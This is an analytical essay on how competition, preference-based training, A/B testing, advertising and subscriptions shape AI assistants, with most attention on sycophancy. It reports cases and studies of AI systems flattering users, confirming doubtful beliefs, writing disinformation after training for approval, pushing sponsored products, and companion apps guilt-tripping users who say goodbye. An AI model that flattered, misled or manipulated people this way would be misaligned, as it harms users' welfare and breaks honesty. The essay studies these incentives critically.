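
### The bliss point

Economists call the amount of something that a person likes best their *bliss point*. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to users' bliss point for validation. If so, competitive selection for more validation would stop there, because a firm whose model gave either more validation or less would lose some users.

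This is more reassuring than an endless race to flatter, but the level of flattery people like best may not be best for them. Suppose, on an invented scale of flattery from 0 to 10, that an assistant's appeal peaks at 6 and its users' welfare peaks at 3, and that each falls with the square of the distance from its peak. Competition moves every firm to 6, where welfare is 9 points below its best. A firm that moved to 3 would lose 9 points of appeal and might not survive. But appeal falls slowly near its peak, so a firm that made its assistant slightly more candid, at 5, would lose only 1 point of appeal and raise welfare by 5.

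Conlon and Schwardmann found that even a large increase in flattery hardly changed demand, which is consistent with a demand curve that is fairly flat around the ordinary level of flattery. They tested only an increase, so their data don't show whether a somewhat blunter chatbot would have lost or gained users.

Several findings suggest that the best level of sycophancy for users is lower than the current one. Cheng and colleagues' flattered participants were less willing to repair their relationships, and Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot gave the right answer less often. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, most of whom had twelve conversations about personal matters with one of the chatbots. By the end, those who got the sycophantic version were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those who got the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70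 on a seven-point scale), although they spent as much time with other people and their mood was no worse. They were also nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to a friend or relative. The harm is small, and the researchers chose topics on which uncritical approval could do damage.

The best level of flattery is probably not zero. A chatbot that told everyone they had behaved unacceptably, as one of Cheng and colleagues' did, would give poor advice and be unpopular. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who credit ChatGPT's validation with real improvements in their mental health, and others who stopped believing its praise once they realised that it would approve of anything. This disbelief limits how much flattery a firm can use, but only with users who notice it.

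The bliss point may also move. Participants in the three-week trial felt increasingly understood, especially with the sycophantic chatbot, even though the chatbots kept no memory between conversations. The memory in commercial assistants could strengthen this effect. The flat trend across 102 models comes from messages about Conlon and Schwardmann's 30 tasks, most of them economic decisions, so models could have become more flattering about people's marriages, for example, without affecting it.

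### Giving up AI for two weeks

Users can see flattery if they look for it, but they may find it harder to notice how an assistant affects the rest of their lives. In 2025, OpenAI and MIT ran a four-week trial in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT under different conditions, such as voice or text. The trial measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence and problematic use. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), which covers the trial and a separate analysis of ChatGPT conversations, found that very heavy use was associated with more signs of dependence.

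The researchers randomly assigned each participant a version of ChatGPT, so the trial can show how the versions differ in their effects on welfare. But participants decided how much to use it, and those who were already lonely or dependent may have used it more. The trial also cannot show which version participants would have chosen.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants, half for two weeks and half for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites. The two-week group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group and saw more people in person. They did not spend significantly more or less time working. Some described asking relatives or colleagues for things they would normally have asked ChatGPT for, such as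 recipes.

Their mood and broader well-being did not change significantly, so this is evidence of one downside of AI use and not of overall harm. The sample also leans towards people who don't much mind going without AI, because everyone in it had been willing to give it up for $40 a week. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), and about a fifth of those who finished the two weeks broke the rules at some point. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for the dropouts and got similar results.

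Only about 3% of the conversations in their data concerned relationships or personal reflection, so flattery about quarrels can't be the main reason for the loneliness. More likely, people with a useful assistant have less need to ask one another for help, so even an entirely honest assistant could have this effect. Because so few conversations are personal, a general assistant could probably be more candid about personal matters without losing many customers, if most of them choose it for help with their work. A companion app would risk losing more, because its customers choose it for personal conversation.

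The experiment's closest test of choice is what people did afterwards. Two weeks after it ended, the people who had gone without AI for longer were still less lonely and said they were using AI less. But about half of all participants shared their ChatGPT records, which showed no significant difference in use between the groups. Some people may have gone back because they reasonably judged that the help was worth being slightly lonelier. Others may never have connected their AI use with loneliness, as the effect was small. An effect of 0.10 standard deviations means that a randomly chosen person from the two-week group would be less lonely than one from the one-day group only about 53% of the time, and 42% of those who gave up AI for two weeks reported little or no change in their social lives.

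The experiment compared AI with no AI, not one assistant with another, so even someone who noticed the effect could do little about it except use AI less. Zhao and colleagues want firms to build assistants that encourage contact between people. A customer who tried such an assistant for an afternoon might notice only that it kept suggesting they call a relative.

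## How training and product tests turn user approval into model behaviour

People influence how an assistant behaves even if they never compare it with a rival, because its developer trains it on their reactions. For example, someone might ask ChatGPT about an angry email they want to send to a colleague and see two answers side by side. One suggests waiting until the morning, the other praises the email's honesty, and the person picks the praise. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* that ChatGPT shows comparisons like this millions of times a day. OpenAI turned the choices into a training signal that staff called LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization".

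Nobody can rate every answer that a model writes during training, so developers train a *preference model* to predict which answers people will prefer. It gives each answer a score *r*. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If 55% of people prefer praise to caution, praise scores 0.2 higher. The developer then has the assistant write many answers and adjusts it to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. In the textbook version, training multiplies the odds of praise over caution by e^(0.2/β), where β is the penalty's strength. An assistant that praised the email 20% of the time before training would do so 65% of the time afterwards if β were 0.1, and 93% of the time if it were 0.05. Training can therefore give almost all users the answer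 that a slight majority prefer.

Developers combine several signals in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for its models, and whether users like them. The weights on these signals can determine whether training encourages flattery. Suppose the main signal lowers a flattering answer's score by 0.1 and the user signal raises it by 0.2. With weights of 80% and 20%, the score falls by 0.04 overall, so training discourages flattery. With weights of 60% and 40%, the score rises by 0.02, so training encourages flattery even though the main signal still has more weight.

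After training, the developer chooses between several finished versions. In an *A/B test*, it gives different versions to randomly chosen users and compares how they behave. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. The developer releases the winning version to everyone and uses their reactions as data for the next round. Training on ratings favours answers that people like, while a test of return rates favours assistants that people come back to. An answer that fully resolves a user's question could therefore be rated highly in training but reduce return rates in the test.

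### Approval and regret in conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined what users approve of in ordinary use, drawing on 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. The researchers call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not match their values. A person with few options, such as a prisoner, is not disempowered in this sense if they see their situation clearly and act on their own values within it. Losing a skill, such as navigating by the stars, counts only if the person needs it to understand the world or act on their values.

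Transcripts rarely reveal what someone values, so the researchers mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation would have one of these effects. They looked for three kinds:

- **Reality distortion:** the assistant confirms a doubtful belief, for example that a user's colleagues are conspiring against them.
- **Value-judgement distortion:** the user relies on the assistant for moral verdicts, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
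- **Action distortion:** the user hands over decisions that depend on their values, for example by having the assistant script every message to someone they are dating.

Another Claude model rated each kind as absent, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, although that is not a demanding standard on a four-level scale.

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and severe potential for the other two kinds was rarer. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of use.

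Sharma and colleagues measured approval using a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each of the three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The pattern held across topics, so it isn't just a result of people rating relationship advice more favourably than code.

However, approval was well below average when there were signs that users had actually made value judgements or taken actions that weren't their own. Users often expressed regret in these conversations, for instance after sending a message that Claude had drafted and then feeling that it "wasn't me". Approval was still above average when users had adopted false beliefs, and most of them kept those beliefs. Ratings can therefore correct harm that users notice, but they reward an assistant for misleading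 people who never find out.

Even when people notice harm, it may have little effect on training, because few return to the same conversation to report it. About 13,000 of the 1.5 million conversations had moderate or severe potential for action distortion, but only about 270 contained signs that the harm had happened. A developer that trains on ratings will see far more people who are pleased with a script than people who regret using it.

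Sharma and colleagues could not tell how the same users would have rated a more restrained answer. They also acknowledge that the high ratings may reflect a lasting wish to defer to the assistant. Someone exhausted by a dispute over an inheritance may be glad, even on reflection, that Claude wrote the awkward letter. In the rated conversations, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June. Training on approval could explain this rise, but people may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

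A more direct test was more reassuring. The researchers had Claude write 3,600 conversations that invited disempowering answers and kept the 360 most likely to get them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each, and a standard preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, picked the best. Its picks were disempowering about as often as answers picked at random. So the preference model did not pass on the bias in the raw ratings, at least on these artificial prompts. But it didn't remove disempowering answers either, and an assistant that already gave them would probably continue to do so.

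### What happened to ChatGPT in 2025

User ratings changed the model at OpenAI. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI began tracking hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use in early 2023, which some staff found odd in a research laboratory. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

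That month, engineers built many candidate versions of GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model, and narrowed them down to the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH did too much to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly, but OpenAI released it on 25 April.

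Many users hated the new version of ChatGPT. When one of them jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began to restore the previous version on Monday. OpenAI blames a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that together they weakened the main signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

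The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off, but none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told the Times that the team had opened a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, managers put the test results ahead of the staff's doubts.

The A/B test may have missed the problem because it averages over users, so mild approval from many people can outweigh intense dislike from a few. People may also enjoy praise more in a small test than after a release, when they may see screenshots of ChatGPT calling everyone else's ideas brilliant too.

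The withdrawal shows that users can punish a firm for sycophancy within days if they notice it, but it did not remove the sycophancy. OpenAI restored a version from late March, called GG, which was among the updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG, and with it the flattery, because it was better than earlier versions at mathematics, science and coding, which users valued.

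ChatGPT's behaviour in those months may have done serious harm. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users. Neither figure shows how many of these people would have had the same problems without ChatGPT.

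In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default. It flattered users less and pushed back against delusions. Stanford psychiatrists and the charity Common Sense Media compared it with GPT-4o and found it better at detecting mental health problems. But some users called it cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, and after these protests it restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). By mid-October, Altman was saying that ChatGPT could be friendlier again because the company had reduced the mental health risks. Users could choose a personality, such as "candid" or "friendly".

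Also in October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". In a message that four employees described to the Times, he wrote that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. One goal in an attached memo was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

A manager with access to the usage data linked a safer model to weaker demand, which is the clearest sign in the episode of a welfare penalty. The size of the penalty is unclear because Google was improving its own models at the time, and GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways besides safety that some users may have disliked.

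On 1 December, Altman followed with a "code red" memo. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that he called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and delayed other projects, including advertising. According to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*, he wanted better personalisation, speed and reliability. Faster and more reliable answers are good for users, but personalisation could help or harm them, since OpenAI had found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse.

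Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* reports that the memo also called for better use of user signals and said OpenAI should top LM Arena. LM Arena is a public ranking based on which of two answers people prefer, so training a model on side-by-side choices also prepares it for the ranking. Schechner and colleagues report that training GPT-4o heavily on such choices did little to improve its results on internal tests of science and reasoning. Engineers kept relying on these choices because the model was popular, although some staff warned that overusing them could make it unsafe.

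OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. That figure probably understates how many people liked its style, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying users, who had to select it in place of the default. Some who selected it were attached enough to start building their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

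OpenAI also said that requests from users who liked GPT-4o had directly shaped the personality of its successors, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Those models therefore kept some of GPT-4o's warmth. But warmth isn't the same as sycophancy, and the comparison of 102 models described earlier found no significant rise in sycophancy since 2024.

### Training models to win over an audience

OpenAI changed several things at once, so its experience can't isolate the effect of training for user approval. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested this effect in a simulation. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news stories. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source material.

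For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini played twenty simulated people with different biographies, who each commented on the messages and chose one. In the simpler training method, El and Zou trained the model on the message the majority preferred and the model's reasoning before writing it. In the other method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They compared each trained model with the original on 1,024 new items per task, and had GPT-4o check the messages for several kinds of harm.

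The table shows some of the results. A gain of 6 points means the trained model won 56% of its contests with the original. The last two columns give the percentage of messages that contained the harm.

| Task and model | Trained on | Gain (points) | Harm | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | choices | 6.26 | misrepresentation | 2.28 | 2.41 |
| Sales, Llama | choices and comments | 5.93 | misrepresentation | 2.28 | 2.60 |
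| Elections, Qwen | choices | 2.41 | disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97 |
| Elections, Llama | choices and comments | 4.87 | disinformation | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Social media, Qwen | choices and comments | 7.51 | disinformation | 1.66 | 4.79 |
| Social media, Llama | choices and comments | 2.43 | disinformation | 7.78 | 5.53 |

The abstract pairs three competitive gains with increases in harmful behaviour, but two of the pairings combine results from different models or training methods. It reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales gain comes from the Llama model trained on choices alone, whose misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%, while the 14.0% rise comes from the Llama model that also learned from comments. For elections, the abstract reports a 4.9% gain in votes alongside 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populism. The vote gain comes from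 Llama, whose disinformation rose by 26.2% and populism by 8.5%. Both of the reported increases in harm come from Qwen, which gained only 2.4 points. The social media figures, a 7.5% gain with 188.6% more disinformation, come from the same model.

Relative increases also make small changes look large. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more misleading pitches in a thousand. El and Zou ran the check three times, and in two of the runs the original and trained models had exactly the same rate, so the whole increase comes from the remaining run. The social media result for Qwen is much more reliable, because disinformation almost tripled and all three runs gave similar results. In one post about a bombing in Pakistan, a model trained with comments raised the death toll from 78 to 80. The disinformation check only looked for numbers that weren't in the source, so it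 would miss a false claim without figures.

Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. Disinformation fell by 14.7% when the model learned from choices alone and by 28.9% when it also learned from comments. El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience defined by age, income and similar traits instead of biographies. Training still made messages more popular, and misrepresentation and populism still rose on average. But disinformation in election messages didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Training for approval can produce harm that nobody asked for, but whether it does depends on the model and on what the audience likes.

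El and Zou also checked whether real people shared the simulated audience's preferences. Thirty-eight people compared pairs of sales pitches for 49 products and preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, which is close to the result in the simulation. The evidence is somewhat weaker than the reported significance test implies, because the test treats all 925 choices as independent even though many came from the same person or concerned the same product. The participants also didn't buy anything, so the experiment couldn't measure how customers react when a product doesn't match its pitch. A customer who was promised a silicone phone case and received one made of something else, for example, could return it and leave an angry review.

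### How long a product test runs

*Analytics at Meta* (2023) describes an experiment in which Facebook sent some users only a few notifications, chosen for relevance. At first these users visited Facebook less, so the change would have looked like a failure in a short test. The team suspected that more satisfied users would eventually use the product more, so it kept the experiment going for a year. Visits slowly recovered, and by the end of the year the users with fewer notifications were using Facebook more than the others.

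The effect of such a change on use can be written as

d(t) = b − (a + b)e^(−t/τ)

where *a* is the initial loss, *b* is the eventual gain and τ is how slowly people adjust. Suppose use falls by 3% at first and eventually settles 1% higher, with a τ of four months. After one month, the test shows a loss of 2.1%. The loss disappears after five and a half months, and after a year there is a gain of 0.8%. A firm that decides after a month will reject the change every time, however carefully it measures.

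Notifications suit this pattern because people can tell when a phone annoys them. They may turn notifications off or delete the app. The practitioner's guide *Push Notifications* points out that the firm then permanently loses a way to reach them. Many notifications also achieve nothing. Meta (2022) found that Instagram's daily digests went largely to active users who would often have seen the same posts anyway.

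A longer test doesn't reveal harms that users don't notice, and it can make a habit-forming version of a product look better, because use leads to more use. Flattery may have a similar effect if its appeal grows with exposure, as the three-week chatbot trial suggested. To detect these harms, a firm would have to measure something other than use.

After withdrawing HH, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised to block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even if the A/B test looked good. Staff judgement may be a more practical safeguard than measuring long-term satisfaction, because a firm doesn't have to wait a year for the results.

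Long tests are hard to run when models change so quickly. OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in August 2025, removed it from ChatGPT the following February, and removed GPT-5.1 in March, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. A year-long test of either would have outlasted the model. A firm could instead test a policy across several models, for example by keeping a random group of users on versions trained without thumbs-up ratings. Meta did something comparable in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, a nine-year experiment in which some Facebook users saw no ads in their feeds. Leaving out ads is simple, but an AI firm would have to train and maintain a second version of every model. It would also have to accept an early loss of users, which is difficult for managers who have less than three months to raise daily use by 5%.

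## How advertising, subscriptions and business sales change the incentive

Whether extra use is worth money to a firm depends on who pays and for what. Let *n* be the number of messages a person sends in a month and *c* the cost of answering one. The monthly profit from that person is

Advertising: (a − c)n

Flat subscription: F − cn

Metered sales: (p − c)n

where *a* is the advertising revenue per message, *F* is the monthly fee and *p* is the price per message. Suppose that an answer costs 2 cents, ads bring in 3 cents a message, the subscription costs $20 and the metered price is 4 cents.

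| Source of revenue | Profit at 300 messages | Profit at 600 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | $3 | $6 |
| Flat subscription | $14 | $8 |
| Metered sales | $6 | $12 |

If a customer's use doubles, a firm that sells ads doubles its profit, while one that sells subscriptions makes $6 less. The subscription firm breaks even on a customer who sends 1,000 messages a month and loses money on anyone who sends more. A flat fee therefore gives the firm a reason to offer an assistant that finishes tasks in fewer messages.

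The subscription fee also gives the firm a reason to use less computing power, which only sometimes saves the user's time. If the firm halves its computing cost per message by using a smaller model, its profit at 300 messages rises from $14 to $17, and customers who can't judge the answers may never notice the change.

### What a loyal subscriber is worth

The monthly figures leave out how long customers stay. If a fraction *k* of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscriber stays for 1/k months and is worth

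(F − cn)/k

in total. At 300 messages a month and a 10% cancellation rate, that is $140. Now suppose the firm makes its assistant warmer and more personal, so that people send 600 messages and only 5% cancel each month. Monthly profit falls to $8, but the average subscriber is now worth $160. Doubling use pays off for the subscription firm whenever it brings cancellations below about 5.7%.

People stay with an assistant because it is useful, because they have come to depend on it, or because it holds two years of their private history that they can't move elsewhere. Under the formula, the firm earns the same in each case. The most profitable subscribers pay every month and hardly use the product, as with gym memberships.

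### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began showing ads on 9 February 2026 to American adults on ChatGPT's free plan and on Go, its $8-a-month plan. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), labelled ads appear below the answer, and more expensive plans have no ads. Free users can turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages a day.

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put annualised ad revenue at $1 billion by 31 August, less than 200 days after launch, with ads available in more than 40 countries. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by October, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told investors to expect ad revenue of $2.5 billion in 2026, $11 billion in 2027 and $100 billion in 2030. The 2030 projection assumes 2.75 billion weekly users, or about $36 per user. Weekly users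 would need to slightly more than double from October, while ad revenue would need to grow a hundredfold from its August rate.

At present, though, OpenAI loses money on free users. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*, describes a working paper by Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze, who put ad revenue at about $1 per free user a year and the computing cost at about $5. In the formula above, *a* is therefore a fifth of *c*. If free users sent twice as many messages and saw twice as many ads, the annual loss on each would rise from $4 to $8. On these figures, OpenAI has no immediate financial reason to keep free users chatting. Its reasons to want more use are that ads may earn more or answers may cost less in future, and that some free users may subscribe.

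Kaiser and Schulze also studied whether the ads work, using sales data from 1,898 online shops and nearly ten billion visits. OpenAI launched ads at different times in different countries, so they could use the European Union, where ads came last, as a control group. A visit from a ChatGPT ad brought an American shop $0.89 in sales, compared with $2.45 from a Google search ad. To get the same return as on Google, an advertiser would have to pay about 26 cents per click on a ChatGPT ad, but the largest account whose prices are public paid $1.72.

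Rijo adds that OpenAI's projections for 2030 imply about $40 a year per free user. If all of it came from clicks at $1.72 each, every user would have to click on 23 ads a year. At 26 cents, it would take 154 clicks, or about three a week. Today's $1 per user amounts to one click every 21 months at $1.72. To reach its target, OpenAI will need far more clicks, or clicks that lead to far more purchases.

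In Frankfurt School of Finance & Management's *ChatGPT advertising delivers more than six times less value for money* (2026), Schulze says that bringing ads closer to the answers could make the ads more effective but could also undermine users' trust. Language models can be steered into recommending sponsored products. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Wu and colleagues gently nudged 23 leading models towards a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative, and most of the models recommended it. The paper's remedy is a short request for a table, which defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models, but a user has to suspect a problem before trying it.

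### What OpenAI promised about time

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) sets out five principles. Ads must serve the company's mission and must not influence answers, advertisers never see conversations, and users can control how OpenAI uses their data. The fifth includes the pledge "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." A columnist in Advisor Perspectives (2026) judged that pledge harder to keep than the ones on ad placement and privacy.

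OpenAI could fully keep its pledge and still have an incentive that conflicts with users' welfare. The pledge doesn't cover return rates, which the company tracks. It also matters less if advertisers pay for results. OpenAI says that in most campaigns, advertisers now pay by the click or aim for an outcome such as a purchase. Under that pricing, an hour's conversation about a bereavement earns almost nothing, while two messages about mattresses might earn $1.72. This gives OpenAI an incentive to steer people towards things they can buy, and the time they spend is a poor measure of whether it does so.

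So far, the evidence suggests that ChatGPT's ads have stayed separate from its answers. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), published by the Brookings Institution, examines who sees the ads. The three researchers had run an audit with Ro Encarnación, which Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes in detail. They set up 91 simulated accounts with the characteristics of different American neighbourhoods and held more than 127,000 conversations. They collected 3,602 ads, about one for every 35 conversations, and the ads were clearly separate from the answers.

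Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to get ads. Each extra $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds by 0.98, so $50,000 more would lower them by about 64%. Race had no significant effect, though the sample was too small to rule one out. The researchers don't know what caused the income pattern, but the simulated people may have talked about different things, or advertisers may have bid for different audiences. If the pattern holds for real users, the people least able to afford an ad-free plan also see the most ads on the free plan.

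The evidence conflicts on whether ads have changed how people treat ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. Kaiser and Schulze estimate that after ads arrived, ChatGPT sent shops 6% to 8% fewer visitors through its unpaid recommendations. Users may have begun to doubt the recommendations, or some may have clicked on the ad instead. The visitors who still came bought as often as before, so it is hard to tell how much trust, if any, was lost.

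### Anthropic's case against ads and OpenAI's case for them

*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI search summaries all carried ads as of May 2026. Anthropic had promised to keep Claude free of ads, and explains why in *Claude is a space to think*. It gives the example of a user who mentions sleeping badly. An assistant without ads can explore causes such as stress, habits or the bedroom, while one with ads also has a reason to look for a sale. Anthropic argues that even ads kept separate from the answers give a firm an incentive to increase how long people use the product and how often they return. It adds that advertising tends to spread through a product once revenue targets depend on it.

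OpenAI's rules have loosened, as Anthropic would have predicted. At launch, OpenAI kept ads away from conversations about health, mental health and politics. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports four changes to the rules between March and August, the last of which admitted some health and finance advertisers. Accepting an ad for a health product doesn't mean placing it beside a conversation about cancer, and the most important rule, that ads do not influence answers, still stands. But OpenAI also says it will explore "more native" ways for businesses to reach people in ChatGPT, and the low value of a click would push it in that direction.

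OpenAI argues that ads preserve access, because most of its users pay nothing and without ads they would get a weaker model, fewer messages or eventually no service. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) supports part of this argument with an economic model of a single firm that chooses the quality, price and number of ads for each of its plans. Premium customers may switch to a cheaper plan if it is good enough, so a firm that earns money only from subscriptions may not serve people who would pay more than they cost. If the value people place on quality is spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the model implies that such a firm offers no useful service to the half who value quality least. Ad revenue can make it profitable to serve them.

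Other people lose in the same model because the firm makes its middle plans, which have some ads, worse than they would be without advertising. Premium customers then have a less attractive plan to switch to, so the firm can charge them more for the same ad-free service. A moderate limit on ads can leave consumers as a whole better off than either a ban or no limit. Ji and colleagues assume a monopoly, so their model doesn't show how competition between platforms would change the result.

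Their comparison with pure subscription also leaves out an option that OpenAI used for more than three years, which was free access without ads, paid for with other money. In a DT Next opinion piece, a researcher who had left OpenAI calls the choice between ads and restricted access false. At $5 each, a billion free users would cost about $5 billion a year. Ads currently cover about a fifth of that, so removing them would cost OpenAI roughly $1 billion a year, which is a fair estimate of the welfare penalty for staying ad-free at its size. If the 2030 projection came true, the same decision would cost $100 billion a year.

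OpenAI and Anthropic each argue for the business model that suits them. OpenAI can show ads to a billion people. Anthropic says its revenue comes from business contracts and paid subscriptions, and businesses accounted for roughly four-fifths of it in 2025. If ads would earn $1 a year per free user, a firm with 50 million free users would give up $50 million a year by not showing them, less than a large advertising campaign might cost. At $40 per user, it would give up $2 billion. Anthropic announced its pledge to forgo ads with a Super Bowl commercial, but it could still change its policy, since it promises only to be open about its reasons if it ever needs to "revisit this approach".

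OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales can't show whether designing for welfare or for engagement wins more customers. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, so ad revenue at an annualised rate of $1 billion would be 5% of that, and less if the rest of the business has grown since. Most of Anthropic's money comes from companies that want software written or documents processed. They would buy the best coding model whether or not its maker showed ads to consumers. A better test would be to offer consumers equally capable assistants at the same price, one with ads and one without, and follow those consumers for a year.

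### Whether an employer wants what its staff would want

Business customers bring in much of the money, so their wishes may shape AI systems more than those of private users. This helps users in some ways. Employers want tasks finished quickly, and they lose money if a system praises a tender instead of correcting an error in it. Sellers who charge by usage earn more from long answers and unnecessary steps, but a finance department that sees the monthly bill can compare the cost of a finished task across suppliers, which few private users could do.

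Employers and staff want different things from an AI system when a feature benefits only one of them. A call centre may prefer a system that tells its workers what to say, because it can then hire less trained people and replace them easily. A worker might prefer one that teaches them to handle difficult callers, which would help them get a better job elsewhere. Employers may also want records of every conversation, partly for good reasons such as security, while an employee might want to ask a basic question without their manager finding out.

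Both sides may miss an effect that they would regret. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced an AI system for spotting growths. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of these examinations before and 22.4% after. The patients may have differed between the two periods, so this is weak evidence that the doctors had lost skill. But a hospital that looked only at results with the AI switched on could not detect such a loss.

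Staff rarely choose the software they work with, and someone who dislikes it can usually stop using it only by changing jobs. Selection in the business market therefore favours whatever the employer measures when buying. This is good for accuracy and speed, but does little for employees' skills or privacy unless they have some say in the purchase.

### Goodbyes in companion apps

Companion apps offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner. Many of them sell subscriptions, so they can help test whether paying protects users from attempts to hold their attention. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested what six popular apps do when a user says goodbye. In one data set, 23% of conversations included a farewell, and in long conversations the share could exceed half, so an app can often tell when a user is about to leave.

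The researchers had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with the companion and then say goodbye. They collected 1,200 replies to these goodbyes and looked for tactics such as guilt ("You're leaving already?") or offering to show a selfie supposedly taken that day.

| App | Ads | Paid extras | Manipulative replies to goodbyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | yes | yes | 59% |
| Talkie | yes | yes | 57% |
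| Replika | no | yes | 31% |
| Character.ai | no | yes | 26.5% |
| Chai | yes | yes | 13.5% |
| Flourish | no | no | 0% |

The five apps that sold extras tried to hold on to departing users 37% of the time on average. The two worst both carried ads, but so did Chai, which did this less often than either of the ad-free apps that sold extras. Replika, which had no ads, did it almost a third of the time. Flourish, the exception, is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, whose charter commits it to a social purpose as well as profit. Six apps are too few to separate the effect of ads from that of ownership or of what each app is for, but the results contradict the claim that doing without ads is enough to protect users.

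De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics in experiments with 3,300 American adults. After a manipulative reply, people stayed and wrote up to 14 times as much as after an ordinary one, mostly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The tactics also made people say they were more likely to leave the app for good and to speak badly of it, especially when the companion sounded needy or coercive.

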